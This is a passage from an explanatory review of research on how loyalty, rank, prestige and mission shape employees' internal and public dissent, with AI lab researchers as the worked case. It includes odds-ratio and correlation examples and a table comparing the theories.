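# How loyalty, status and mission affect employees' willingness to challenge their employer, and what wealth changes at AI labs

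## What identification, status, mission and dissent mean

An employee who believes their employer is doing something wrong can tell a manager, go to a regulator or a reporter, refuse to take part, resign, or say nothing. Researchers in management and psychology have studied this choice for about forty years. Fear of losing the job explains some of the silence, and attachment to the employer may explain some more. People who define themselves by their employer, hold high rank in it, or believe in its stated mission may be slow to oppose it, and even slower when outsiders can hear. This matters especially at AI companies, because their staff are often the only people who know what an unreleased system can do and how carefully anyone has checked it.

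Senior, respected and well-paid employees may be the least likely to object, even though they seem best placed to do so, since they have savings, other employers want them, and managers listen to them. Employees seem to suspect this. In a survey for Kennedy's dissertation, *Power and Dissent* (2012), 73 percent of respondents thought that moving up a hierarchy makes a person more responsible for the organization's ethics, but only 42 percent thought that power inclines people to live up to this responsibility. The same percentage said that advancing makes people less ethical. These are opinions about bosses and are weak evidence of how bosses behave. Studying their behavior requires careful definitions, because "loyalty", "status" and "speaking up" each cover several different things.

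### Identification, and what it is not

Organizational identification is how far a person has merged their sense of self and self-worth with their membership of an organization. The concept is based on social identity theory, the view in social psychology that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, brought the theory into management research and defined identification as a perception of oneness with a group. A 2022 review, *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, still opens with a version of that definition.

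*Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) describes the core of identification as a person considering herself a member of the organization, the membership mattering to her, and her having feelings about it. She usually also adopts the organization's values, goals and beliefs, but not always. The paper deliberately leaves behavior out of the definition and treats it as a probable result of identification. If defending the company were part of the definition, a finding that identified employees defend the company would be true by construction.

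People often confuse identification with commitment, which is a favorable attitude toward the organization. A committed employee thinks well of the company and wants to stay, but she sees herself as separate from it and could feel the same about another firm. An identified employee takes what happens to the company as happening to her. Questionnaires for the two correlate strongly, and some commitment items sound much like identification ("I really feel as if this organization's problems are my own"). Still, Ashforth and colleagues cite several studies that distinguish the two measures. Commitment correlates more strongly with job satisfaction, while identification correlates more strongly with work beyond the job description.

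An employee can also identify with an employer and be unhappy. Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994), in *Organizational Images and Member Identification*, describe staff of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey while the press was attacking the agency over homeless people in its bus terminal. One employee told of a colleague who ran the Lincoln Tunnel and had nothing to do with the terminal, but still had to answer for it at a neighborhood cookout. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, angry customers mailed oil-soaked, cut-up credit cards to the staff of Exxon's card center. Someone who merely liked the job could dismiss this more easily than someone who thought of herself as an Exxon person.

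Fear of retaliation is another distinct factor, and researchers measure it separately. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a study of telecom employees in Pakistan, treats the perceived threat of retaliation as its own variable, alongside the perceived seriousness of the wrongdoing. An employee who fears retaliation recognizes the wrongdoing and would like to report it. An employee who identifies with the company might stay silent without any fear, because reporting would feel like a betrayal or because the practice does not look wrong to her. Legal protection and wealth help with fear, but it is much less clear that they affect loyalty or whether an employee sees a practice as wrong.

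Identification can be shallow or deep. A laboratory experiment usually produces what Ashforth and colleagues call situated identification, a sense of belonging that cues in the room trigger and that fades when the session ends. Years inside a firm can produce deep identification, in which the organization becomes part of how a person thinks about herself in general. An hour in a made-up group is at best a rough substitute for those years, which limits what such experiments can show about employees.

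People also identify with more than their employer. Looking back after 35 years in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now focus less on the organization and more on the other things people identify with, because these often matter even more. A researcher can identify with her team or her field, for example. If her company and her field disagree about what is acceptable, strong identification could lead her to side with either one.

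The best-known account of where identification comes from is the group engagement model of Tom Tyler and Steven Blader (2003). In this model, identification rests on two judgments, which *Identity judgements, work engagement and organizational citizenship behavior* summarizes as pride and respect. Pride is a member's sense of how outsiders rate the group, and respect is her sense of her own standing inside it. Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, add that both depend partly on whether members think the group's procedures are fair. On this account, employees should identify strongly with a famous employer that treats them well, and the most honored employees should identify with it most.

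### Rank, professional standing and employer prestige

Calling someone "elite" can mean that she holds high rank in her organization, is respected in her profession, or works somewhere famous. A vice president at an obscure insurer has only high rank, while a new graduate at a famous laboratory may have only her employer's fame.

Rank is a position in the formal hierarchy, as recorded in job titles and organization charts. It usually brings both power and status, which Magee and Galinsky (2008) distinguish in *Social Hierarchy*. Power is asymmetric control over resources that somebody values. For example, deciding who joins a high-profile project gives a manager power only over people who want to join it. Status is the respect or admiration that others give, so an achievement that nobody notices doesn't add to it.

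Status and power tend to reinforce each other, since organizations give budgets to people they respect, but a person can have one without much of the other. Magee and Galinsky expect people with status but little power to struggle in negotiations. They also expect observers to judge someone harshly for holding power without much status, because that person seems not to have earned the position.

Professional standing is status among peers in the field, inside and outside the firm, and it need not match rank. Magee and Galinsky point out that a subordinate may have technical expertise that the supervisor depends on, and that one party's power over another shrinks when the weaker party can get the same resources elsewhere. A well-known scientist with no direct reports can therefore have more power than her rank suggests.

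Employer prestige is the standing that outsiders grant an organization and that its members share in. Dutton and colleagues quote a salesman who had moved to 3M from a small, unknown firm. He no longer had to explain why he was there, and he enjoyed being "somebody" for a change. They also distinguish an organization's reputation, meaning what outsiders actually believe about it, from what members think outsiders believe. The second, rather than the first, affects how strongly members identify with the organization. The two can differ widely. Top managers at Dow Corning Wright, which made silicone breast implants, seemed unaware of how badly their reputation had been damaged, and this delayed their response to the crisis.

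These kinds of status differ in what an employee keeps after leaving. She loses her rank and most of her employer's prestige, apart from a line on her résumé, but keeps her professional standing. A person whose status comes mainly from her title or her employer's name therefore has more to lose from a break with the firm than an equally admired person whose reputation doesn't depend on it. A study that groups them together as "high status" could easily find no effect.

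### What a mission adds

A mission is a purpose beyond profit that an organization claims and that its members take as a reason to work there. It makes high-ranking employees responsible for that purpose as well as the budget, and they may feel that they protect it best by staying in their positions. It gives employees with professional standing a reason to prefer this employer over others that would pay as much, which makes outside offers worth less to them than the terms suggest. It also adds a moral element to employer prestige. If a famous firm is supposed to be saving lives, its employees can feel that they are good people as well as successful ones, and an attack on the firm then threatens both feelings.

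There is some evidence that a valued purpose strengthens identification. Vardi, Wiener and Poppa (1989), cited by Dutton and colleagues, compared two matched Israeli firms that made similar products, one for the military and one for the commercial market. Members of the military supplier identified more strongly with their firm. Dutton and colleagues suggest that the social value Israelis place on military work could explain this, but with only two firms in the study, any other difference between them could also explain it.

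A mission also gives members a standard to hold the organization to, which an ordinary company may lack. For example, employees of a soft-drink maker could hardly argue that selling more soft drinks betrays a mission to benefit humanity.

### Forms of dissent

Principled dissent is an effort to protest or change a practice that one thinks is morally wrong. Jill Graham, a management scholar, set out the idea in a 1986 essay and listed the forms it takes. A person can criticize the practice inside the organization, report it to someone outside, block it (for instance, by refusing to do her part of the work), or resign and explain why. The explanation matters because others can't see that her resignation is a protest if she says she is leaving to spend time with family.

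Internal voice means raising a concern with colleagues, managers or official channels. Public dissent means criticizing the employer to outsiders, such as regulators or the press, or on social media. A resignation with an explanation can be either, depending on whether the employee sends the explanation to a manager or publishes it online. Whistleblowing, in the usual definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, is disclosure by a current or former member of an organization of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone able to act on it. That person may be inside or outside the organization, so whistleblowing can be internal voice or public dissent.

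The distinction between internal and external reporting can be unclear. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations* describes Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose audit and investigation unit takes reports by web, mail and voice message. The unit is outside the reporter's chain of command, so some would call this external reporting, but the unit is still part of Gavi.

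We can't draw conclusions about public dissent from results about internal voice, which is much easier to study. The first reason is that the acts differ. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish moral objection, which means challenging a questionable practice in front of people who are often complicit in it, from whistleblowing, which typically means telling people about something clearly unethical that they did not know about. An employee with the nerve to contradict colleagues to their faces may still be unwilling to expose them.

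Internal and external dissent also seem to have different causes, and the same factor may even encourage one while discouraging the other. *Nurse Managers' Toxic Leadership* reports that nurses under more toxic managers had a stronger intention to report misconduct externally, and cites other work in which ethical leadership made nurses readier to use internal channels. Loyalty could also have opposite effects. An employee who cares about the firm might, for that reason, complain constantly to her manager but never talk to a journalist. A survey that covered only internal voice would make her look like a brave dissenter.

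Finally, public dissenters are a selected group. People usually go to a superior first, and turn to the press or the police only if that fails, according to *Reporting Misconduct of a Coworker to Protect a Patient*. Those who reach the second step have already found the first useless, so they differ from the average employee with a concern. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of whistleblowing intentions, found only five studies of which reporting channel people prefer. Three found people more willing to use internal channels than externally run ones, and the remaining evidence conflicts.

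### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are a hard case

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, combine nearly all of these ties. Both are famous, and both claim a public-interest mission. OpenAI says it exists to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic says it exists to help the world through the arrival of such systems safely. Their senior researchers have rare skills that rivals compete to hire, so a researcher who quarrels with her employer can find another job quickly. Fear of losing their jobs should therefore restrain these researchers much less than it restrains most employees, but attachment to their employer should restrain them much more.

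Pay also complicates dissent, because much of it comes as equity, meaning shares or options to buy them at a set price. Equity normally vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually by staying. Suppose a company grants a researcher 4,800 shares over four years, with 1,200 vesting on her first anniversary and 100 more each month after that. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 1,800 shares and loses the other 3,000. Unvested equity therefore gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Vested equity gives her some freedom, since at the labs it can be worth enough that she no longer needs a salary. That freedom is limited because shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, and a scandal she starts could lower their price.

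### Reading an odds ratio

Many studies on rank and reporting give their results as odds ratios. The odds of reporting are the number of people who report divided by the number who stay silent, so if 6 report and 4 stay silent, the odds are 1.5. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds, above 1 means the first group's odds are higher, and below 1 means they are lower.

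A hypothetical agency has 100 senior and 100 junior employees. Ten seniors notice wrongdoing, and 6 of them report it. Thirty juniors notice wrongdoing, and 12 of them report it.

| Who counts | Senior odds of reporting | Junior odds of reporting | Odds ratio, senior to junior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | 6 to 94 (0.064) | 12 to 88 (0.136) | 0.47 |
| Only those who noticed | 6 to 4 (1.5) | 12 to 18 (0.67) | 2.25 |

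Among those who noticed, seniors were 1.5 times as likely as juniors to report (60 percent against 40 percent), even though the odds ratio is 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages when the behavior is rare, as in the first row, but the two differ more when it is common.

The choice of which employees to count can mislead even more. The same seniors appear half as willing to report as juniors in one row and considerably more willing in the other, though both rows are correct. Kennedy found this pattern in real survey data from more than 11,000 employees of 22 US federal agencies. Higher rank went with lower odds of perceiving and reporting unethical activity, but among employees who did perceive some, it went with higher odds of dissent.

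## Why these ties might silence people, and why they might not

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab hears that managers have cut the safety tests for a new model from six weeks to one. Before she can object, she has to notice the change, judge it wrong, feel responsible for doing something, decide to act, and choose whom to tell. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described a similar sequence in 1970 for bystanders in an emergency. Whistleblowing research often starts later in this sequence. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) models the decisions of members who already believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, which leaves out anyone whose loyalty kept her from believing it.

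A person dissents only if she completes all five steps, so her chance of dissenting is the product of her chances of completing each step once she reaches it. If a promotion doubles the chance that she hears about the shortened tests and halves the chance that she thinks them wrong, her overall chance of dissenting stays the same. Many theories that seem to contradict one another describe different steps, so they can all be correct.

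### Seeing nothing wrong

Loyalty can silence people before they feel any conflict. According to social identity theory, members want to see their group as better than other groups, and Conroy and colleagues explain that this supports members' self-esteem. If a researcher thinks of herself as part of the lab, calling it reckless means calling herself a little reckless, so she has a motive to look for a kinder explanation. Perhaps the six weeks included a lot of waiting, or the team has better tools now. Once she finds an explanation that seems good enough, she stops looking. This is motivated perception rather than lying, because she believes the explanation.

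One week of testing is easier to explain away than a forged test report, because how much testing is enough is a matter of judgment. Motivated perception should therefore keep loyal employees quiet about judgment calls much more than about fraud.

In 1998, Janet Dukerich, Roderick Kramer and Judi McLean Parks described a more extreme condition called over-identification. As Conroy and colleagues summarize it, a person comes to depend on membership of the organization for almost all her needs. She no longer sees herself as distinct from it and may suppress feelings of dissent, support unethical behavior and overwork. Over-identification acts later than motivated perception, because the researcher has already thought that the tests were too short before she pushes the thought away. Identification may also have to pass a threshold before it has much effect on dissent. If so, fitting a single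 straight line to survey data from all employees would understate its effect on the most devoted.

### Excusing what one would normally condemn

An employee can also know that something breaks an ethical norm and still feel no need to object. *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2011), by Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham, examines unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning unethical acts that employees commit to help their organization. *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* gives the examples of destroying incriminating files and exaggerating to the public. Umphress and Bingham proposed that identifying with an employer and having a good relationship with it can lead to such acts through neutralization, in which a person overlooks the moral content of what she is doing.

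The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement and listed ways people do it. They rename the act (the lab is "streamlining" its tests), compare it with something worse (a rival barely tests at all), hold whoever gave the order responsible, or play down the harm. Any of these would let the researcher admit that the lab broke its own rule without concluding that she should tell anyone.

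Umphress and Bingham wanted to explain misconduct rather than silence, but the two overlap. Hiding a damaging fact from the public can be misconduct, and someone who has excused a practice sees nothing to report. Gratitude may matter as well as loyalty. Two field studies in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) found that the effect of identifying with an employer depended on how strongly people believed in returning good treatment. A generous employer may therefore have more influence over an employee who feels indebted than over an equally loyal one who thinks she earned everything she got.

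### Loyal members who object

Dominic Packer, a psychologist, argued in 2008 that loyalty can also produce dissent. His normative conflict model concerns the gap between what a group does and what a member thinks it should do. Dahling and Gutworth applied the model to workplaces in *Loyal rebels?* (2017). Strong identification makes a member conform when she sees no gap, but dissent when she sees one, because she cares enough about the group to want to improve it. A member who sees the same gap but identifies weakly is more likely to disengage, which means she does her job, keeps her distance and perhaps looks for another employer.

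Dahling and Gutworth also explain why a gap would move anyone to act, using cognitive dissonance theory. In this theory, people find conflicting beliefs distressing and try to resolve the conflict. A member who is proud of her group but thinks it is doing wrong feels this discomfort, and she could relieve it by dissenting. She could also relieve it by deciding that the practice is fine after all, which is motivated perception again. Both theories start with the same discomfort but differ on how loyal people usually relieve it.

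The model could explain why findings conflict. Dahling and Gutworth list studies in which employees who identified with their organization were more likely to break rules for its good, and others in which they were less likely or no different. Suppose that 5 percent of strong identifiers and 10 percent of weak identifiers challenge a rule when they see no gap, perhaps because it is a nuisance, and that 40 percent and 20 percent do when they see one. Whether strong identifiers challenge the rule more often overall then depends on how many employees see a gap.

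| Employees who see a gap | Strong identifiers who object | Weak identifiers who object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 40% | 19% | 14% |

A survey could find that loyalty lowers dissent, raises it or makes no difference, depending only on the company surveyed. The table also assumes that strong and weak identifiers are equally likely to see a gap, but motivated perception gives us reason to doubt this. If 20 percent of weak identifiers see a gap but only 10 percent of strong identifiers do, then 12 percent of weak identifiers and 8.5 percent of strong identifiers object. Loyalty would then reduce dissent overall, even though it doubles the chance that someone who sees a gap will object.

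Whether loyal employees object also depends on who the practice harms. Packer expects people who identify strongly with a group to dissent particularly when they think the group is harming itself. Shortened tests could be such a case, since a failure after release would damage the lab. But if the lab conceals a defect that outsiders will probably never discover, the lab gains and other people lose, so Packer's model gives less reason to expect loyal employees to object.

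Dahling and Gutworth studied constructive deviance, which means breaking a group's rules for the group's benefit while following a broader ethical standard. That standard often comes from a profession. For example, a psychologist whose clinic is careless with confidential information can appeal to the American Psychological Association's ethics code. But constructive deviance can also be very mild, as in their example of a restaurant employee who accepts an expired gift certificate to keep a good customer. Their tests supported the model for this general kind of behavior, but the results may not extend to an act as serious as testifying against one's employer.

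### How a mission can work both ways

Employees who believe in a mission can excuse bad means because they serve a good end, which Bandura calls moral justification. Suppose the researcher believes the world will be safer if her lab stays ahead of less careful rivals. Cutting five weeks of tests keeps the lab ahead, so she can see the cut as a contribution to safety. Public criticism would then seem harmful to her as well as disloyal, because it would help the rivals.

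But employees can also treat the mission as a promise. Management researchers use the term psychological contract for an employee's beliefs about what she and her employer owe each other, most of it unwritten. Transactional terms cover things like pay, and relational terms cover things like job security and career development. *Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) added ideological terms, under which the employer owes real commitment to a cause. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2023) explains that breaking these terms, unlike breaking a promise about pay, harms outsiders, such as a hospital's patients, and the employee loses nothing she could bargain to get back. She also has her own obligation to the cause, which gives her a reason to feel responsible when the employer abandons it.

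Employees may respond to such a breach without dissenting. Deng and colleagues studied 362 medical professionals and 129 of their supervisors. Professionals who thought their hospital had abandoned its cause dwelt on the breach and reaffirmed their own values. They then took more initiative in serving patients and worked on improving their skills. The pattern was stronger among those who identified with their profession. The study measured this extra effort rather than complaints, so we don't know whether the same people also confronted the hospital. But extra effort may substitute for dissent. A researcher upset about the shortened tests could spend her weekends testing the model herself and feel she had done her part.

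Whether a mission helps an employer defend its decisions or helps employees challenge them probably depends on how specific the mission is. A lab that promises only to benefit humanity can defend almost any decision as a step toward that goal. But if a lab has promised six weeks of testing before every release, employees can cite that promise when it plans to test for less.

### Rank and responsibility

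Jill Graham, whose 1986 essay defined principled dissent, expected rank to increase it. Three factors can overcome fear of repercussions, according to a summary of the literature on the business news site SmartBrief: how serious the issue is, how responsible the employee feels, and whether she can feasibly respond. All three should make senior people more likely to dissent. A vice president who is in the meeting where someone proposes to shorten the tests learns of the plan early. She shares in the decision, so she has reason to feel responsible, and she may be able to reverse it.

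Kennedy's theory of power attainment in *Power and Dissent* predicts the reverse. Rank gives people more freedom to dissent, but they have to rise through the organization to get it. Kennedy argues that advancing makes people identify more with the group, which leads them to adopt its moral views. By the time the researcher is a vice president, she may no longer see a moral problem in practices she could now safely challenge.

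Kennedy's survey of federal employees offers some evidence for both views. Senior staff perceived less wrongdoing, but they dissented more when they did perceive it. The survey can't show that promotion changed anyone's views, because agencies may promote people who already saw little wrong, or subordinates may keep bad news from their bosses.

Responsibility can also discourage dissent. If the vice president approved the shorter tests, objecting to them now means admitting her own mistake, while a junior researcher who had no say in the decision can object without admitting one.

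### Deciding to act

An employee who sees a problem and feels responsible still has to decide whether to act, do nothing or leave. One deterrent to acting is the discomfort of going against her own group, which identity economics treats as a cost like any other.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyalty makes members of an organization slower to leave ("exit") and more likely to complain ("voice"). A loyal member puts off leaving because she hopes the organization will recover, and she complains to help it recover. Without loyalty, the members who care most about quality might leave first, and the organization would lose its best critics.

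Hirschman saw that too much loyalty could reduce a person's influence. Managers listen to a complaint partly because the person might leave, so they have less reason to listen to someone too loyal to do so. He discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Colleagues came to treat them as the official skeptics, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The doubters could also tell themselves that policy would be even worse without them. Their loyalty led them to object internally, but their objections had little effect on the war.

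Respect from colleagues also affects how much an employee risks by dissenting. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) describes a member's status in a group as a balance of "idiosyncrasy credits" that exists in other members' minds. A member earns credits by doing the group's work well, having other qualities the group values, and conforming while she is new. She loses them when she departs from what the group expects, and when they run out the group stops regarding her as a member. Hollander also suggested that a high-status member loses fewer credits than a marginal one for the same deviation. A respected researcher therefore has more credits than a new hire and loses fewer with each objection.

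People may not use the credits they have. Hollander thought a strong wish to belong would keep them from doing so, and the members with the most credits earned some of them by conforming. He also thought leaders can depart much more freely from norms that apply to everyone than from the expectations of their own role. A research director could probably question a product plan without much trouble. But if colleagues expect a director to defend the lab to outsiders, she could lose many of her credits by criticizing it on television, especially if they begin to doubt that she sincerely wants to belong.

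People in some roles may also be expected to dissent. Hollander noted that a leader whose group wants innovation may lose status by avoiding risks, and a head of safety who never objects to anything could lose respect in the same way. People also have separate standing in each group they belong to, so a scientist could use up all her standing at the company by objecting and still have plenty in her field.

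Phillips and Zuckerman (2001) argued in *Middle-Status Conformity* that people of middle status deviate least. If only credits mattered, freedom to deviate would instead rise steadily with status. Those at the top feel secure, and those at the bottom are already outsiders, but those in the middle can still lose their place. The evidence came from Silicon Valley law firms, which risked their acceptance in a desirable part of the market by opening a family law practice, and from securities analysts, who risked theirs by publishing a "sell" rating. Middle-status firms and analysts were the least likely to do these things. By analogy, a lab's middle managers should be quieter than both its famous scientists and its newest staff.

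*Middle-Status Conformity Revisited* (Prato, Kypraios and colleagues, 2019) notes that Phillips and Zuckerman expected this pattern only in "a rather narrow range of contexts", though some readers treat it as a general law. The hierarchy has to be stable enough for people at the top to feel safe, but people in the middle must be able to fall. People at the bottom need another audience to turn to, or they will conform even harder to gain acceptance. A young company that reorganizes every few months may not make anyone feel safe.

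Prato and colleagues also found a case where the pattern reverses. They studied conductors of US symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969, when German and Austrian conductors had higher status because of their origins. The middle ranks of this group conformed most, but among conductors from elsewhere, the middle ranks conformed least and the most successful were cautious. Prato and colleagues explain that success gives less security to people who lack inherited status, which can depend on gender or race as well as country of origin. One senior researcher might therefore feel much freer to object than another who is equally senior. But departing from musical convention is very different from objecting to wrongdoing, so the study is only a reason to look for the same pattern in dissent.

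### Choosing between inside and outside

Hirschman used "voice" for everything from a quiet word with a manager to a campaign to rouse public opinion, so his claim that loyalty activates voice doesn't specify which channel a loyal person will choose. The normative conflict model suggests she will choose whichever one she thinks will help the group. That is usually an internal channel, which can fix the problem without embarrassing anyone, but she might go public if the internal channels have failed and she thinks only outside pressure can stop the organization from harming itself.

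Her colleagues' reactions should push her in the same direction. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, which reports experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break its norms when this also opposed the other side's norms. Participants punished deviations toward the other side more heavily, and strong identifiers were especially severe. Companies differ from political camps, but staff who regard journalists or regulators as hostile could see a leak as joining the enemy. An employee might get a better hearing by complaining that the lab is starting to behave like its competitors.

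The table below gives each theory's predictions. Few separate internal voice from public dissent, and several don't cover rank, so an asterisk marks each entry that extends a theory beyond its original claims.

| Theory | Main step | Internal voice | Public dissent | Effect of rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated perception | Noticing and judging | Strong identifiers object less | Strong identifiers object less | Lowers dissent if rank strengthens identification* |
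| Over-identification | Judging and deciding | The most devoted suppress their objections | Even rarer than internal voice* | No prediction |
| Neutralization and moral disengagement | Judging | Lower, because the practice seems excusable* | Lower, and employees may help to conceal the practice* | No prediction |
| Normative conflict model | Judging and deciding | Strong identifiers object more if they see a gap, less if they don't | Higher only if they think publicity will help the group* | No prediction |
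| Graham on principled dissent | Noticing and feeling responsible | Higher among those who feel responsible | Higher among those who feel responsible | Raises dissent |
| Power attainment | Judging | Lower among those who have advanced | Lower among those who have advanced* | Lowers dissent overall, but frees those who still see a problem |
| Hirschman on loyalty | Deciding | Loyal members complain more | Possible, but later than internal voice* | Raises voice if rank brings influence* |
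| Idiosyncrasy credits | Deciding | Respected members can afford more | Costly for leaders whose role is to defend the group* | Gives latitude on common norms, little on the role itself |
| Middle-status conformity | Deciding | Lowest in the middle* | Lowest in the middle* | Dissent falls and then rises with status* |
| Ideological contracts | Judging and feeling responsible | Higher after a breach, unless extra work for the cause replaces it* | Possible, since the victims are outsiders* | No prediction |

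## Surveys of attitudes and intentions

Researchers usually use questionnaires to find out whether loyal employees object more or less than others. Some questions measure how strongly respondents identify with their employer, or how committed they are to it, and others ask what they would do about wrongdoing. The researchers then check whether the two sets of answers are correlated.

Most of these surveys give their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that more loyal employees tend to be more willing to report, a negative one means that they tend to be less willing, and one near 0 means that knowing an employee's loyalty does little or nothing to predict their willingness. To show what different sizes mean in practice, the table below divides employees into a more loyal half and a less loyal half, and gives the percentage of each that is also in the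 half of the workforce more willing to report. The percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | More willing, among the more loyal half | More willing, among the less loyal half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| .1 | 53% | 47% |
| .2 | 56% | 44% |
| .3 | 60% | 40% |
| .5 | 67% | 33% |

Hardly any correlation in this research is much above .3, so even where the results are clearest, many loyal employees would stay silent and many detached ones would speak up.

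### Reporting inside the organization

Loyalty usually goes with more willingness to report wrongdoing internally. *Psychological mechanisms linking ethical climate to employee whistle-blowing intention* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 667 employees of Chinese organizations in two waves in 2016. Employees who thought their workplace had a good ethical climate were more willing to use internal channels. They also identified more with their workplace, and people who identified more were more willing to report, which helped to account for the result. Moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image, also helped to account for it.

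Identification made less difference among employees who dislike taking risks. This fits the idea that loyalty gives people a reason to report problems but doesn't make reporting safer. A loyal but cautious employee may want her company to fix a problem and still wait for someone else to report it.

Odri, Volarov and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention*, surveyed 220 employees in Serbia, recruited partly through Instagram and LinkedIn. The employees answered four questions about how hard they would try to report wrongdoing inside the organization, and four about reporting it outside. The survey measured commitment rather than identification, though one of its items was "I feel a strong sense of belonging to this organization". It left out the kind of commitment in which people stay because they have no better option.

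Commitment correlated at .31 with the intention to report internally, so about 60 percent of the more committed half would be in the more willing half. But committed employees also feared retaliation less (a correlation of −.24) and were more likely to believe that what happens to them at work depends on their own actions (.27). Odri and colleagues therefore ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The coefficient for commitment was .16, so if two employees are alike in fear, sense of control, age, gender and education, but one is a standard deviation more committed, we should expect her intention to report to be 0.16 standard deviations higher.

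Whether .31 or .16 is the better estimate depends on why committed people are less afraid. If commitment makes them trust their managers, their lower fear is part of the effect of commitment, and .31 is closer to the truth. If decent managers make people both committed and unafraid, .31 overstates the effect of commitment because it includes the effect of good management. Odri and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. People may even become more committed after they see the company handle a complaint well.

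Employees who believe in a public mission also seem more willing to report misconduct. Public administration researchers call a person's wish to serve the public through her work *public service motivation*. *Does a Public Service Ethic Encourage Ethical Behaviour?* used a survey of 477 employees of a large state agency and found that those with more of this motivation said they were more willing to report unethical conduct within the agency. These employees also tended to have supervisors who behaved more ethically, so some of them may have been more willing because they expected their reports to be better received.

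### Reporting to outsiders

In the Serbian survey, commitment predicted what employees would tell a manager, but not whether they were willing to go to the police, an anti-corruption agency or the media. Its correlation with the intention to report externally was −.03, and its regression coefficient was −.01. This doesn't fit most theories of why loyalty silences people, which predict that it does so most strongly when outsiders can hear.

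With 220 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −.16 to .10. A strong tendency for committed employees to avoid going to outsiders is therefore unlikely in this group, but a modest one is possible. Odri and colleagues also suggest how two effects could cancel out. Committed employees may hold back because publicity would hurt the organization, while uncommitted ones may not care enough about it to report anything at all.

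Employees who feared retaliation more were less willing to report internally (a coefficient of −.27) and more willing to report externally (.16). Perhaps people who expect their managers to punish them decide to go straight to the authorities. Or people who already lean toward reporting externally may be more afraid because they expect the company to react more harshly. Odri and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fear went with weaker intentions to report externally and one in which it went with stronger intentions. If fear does lead employees to report externally, making them feel safer could reduce public dissent, because more of them would take their concerns to a manager instead.

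Together, the factors in the survey explained 28 percent of the variation in intentions to report internally but only 7 percent of the variation in intentions to report externally. The questionnaire therefore did not capture most of what makes someone willing to go to a regulator or a reporter.

Accountants in Barbados gave answers closer to what the theories predict. Alleyne (2016), in *The influence of organisational commitment and corporate ethical values*, surveyed 236 accountants who worked inside companies rather than for accounting firms. Those who were highly committed to their company and thought it had strong ethical values were more willing to report internally and less willing to report externally. This could reflect loyalty, or confidence that the company would act on an internal report, making an external one unnecessary. If it was confidence, the same accountants might go to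 a regulator if the company ignored them.

Alleyne also found that even accountants with low commitment were reluctant to report anywhere if they expected reporting to harm them a lot and had little trust in the reporting system.

*Relationship Between Organizational Identification and Whistleblowing* (Keles and Kiral Ozkan, 2015) is one of the few tests that measure identification itself. Keles and Kiral Ozkan gave questionnaires to the workers of a company in Bursa, Turkey, that makes durable consumer goods, and analyzed 205 responses, 97 percent of them from men. They classed workers who averaged above 3 on Mael and Ashforth's six-question scale as high identifiers and the rest as low identifiers, then compared which ways of reporting each group preferred.

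| Preference | Low identifiers (92) | High identifiers (113) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside rather than inside | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Anonymous rather than open | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Informal rather than formal | 28.3% | 26.5% |

None of these differences is close to statistically significant. If identification made no difference to the choice between inside and outside, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 85 percent of the time.

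The study is too small to rule out a real effect, though. Only 17 workers preferred outside channels, 8 of them low identifiers and 9 high. Even if strong identification made workers half as likely to prefer outside channels, a sample this small would probably not detect it. The factory also had an "open door" policy, under which any worker could meet senior managers on certain days of the week, so workers had less reason to go outside. A preference between two channels also doesn't measure how willing someone is to use either. A worker who would almost never report anything, but would choose his supervisor if forced to, counts as preferring internal reporting.

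According to the paper's printed scoring rule, workers counted as preferring internal channels if their internal score was *lower* than their external score. That makes sense only if low scores meant agreement, which the paper doesn't specify. If the rule is backwards, the figures for how many workers preferred each channel are wrong, but the two groups still answered almost identically.

Loyalty to a profession may matter more than loyalty to an employer when employees decide whether to report wrongdoing outside their organization. Chiasson's Louisiana Tech University dissertation, *Organizational-professional conflict and the whistleblowing intentions of professional accountants*, analyzed 300 responses from members of three accounting bodies. Commitment to the profession was directly related to external whistleblowing intentions, while commitment to the employer was related only indirectly.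 Accountants have a professional code and a licensing system to be loyal to. AI researchers have no comparable code, although their peers' opinion of them does matter.

### Too little loyalty and too much

In *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing*, Somers and Casal (1994) used a national sample of management accountants to compare two older ideas about committed employees. In one, the committed employee is a reformer who reports wrongdoing to put the organization right. In the other, she is an "organization man" who goes along with whatever it does. Somers and Casal tested each idea both as a straight line and as a curve, because a survey that looks only for a steady rise or fall could miss an effect that changes direction.

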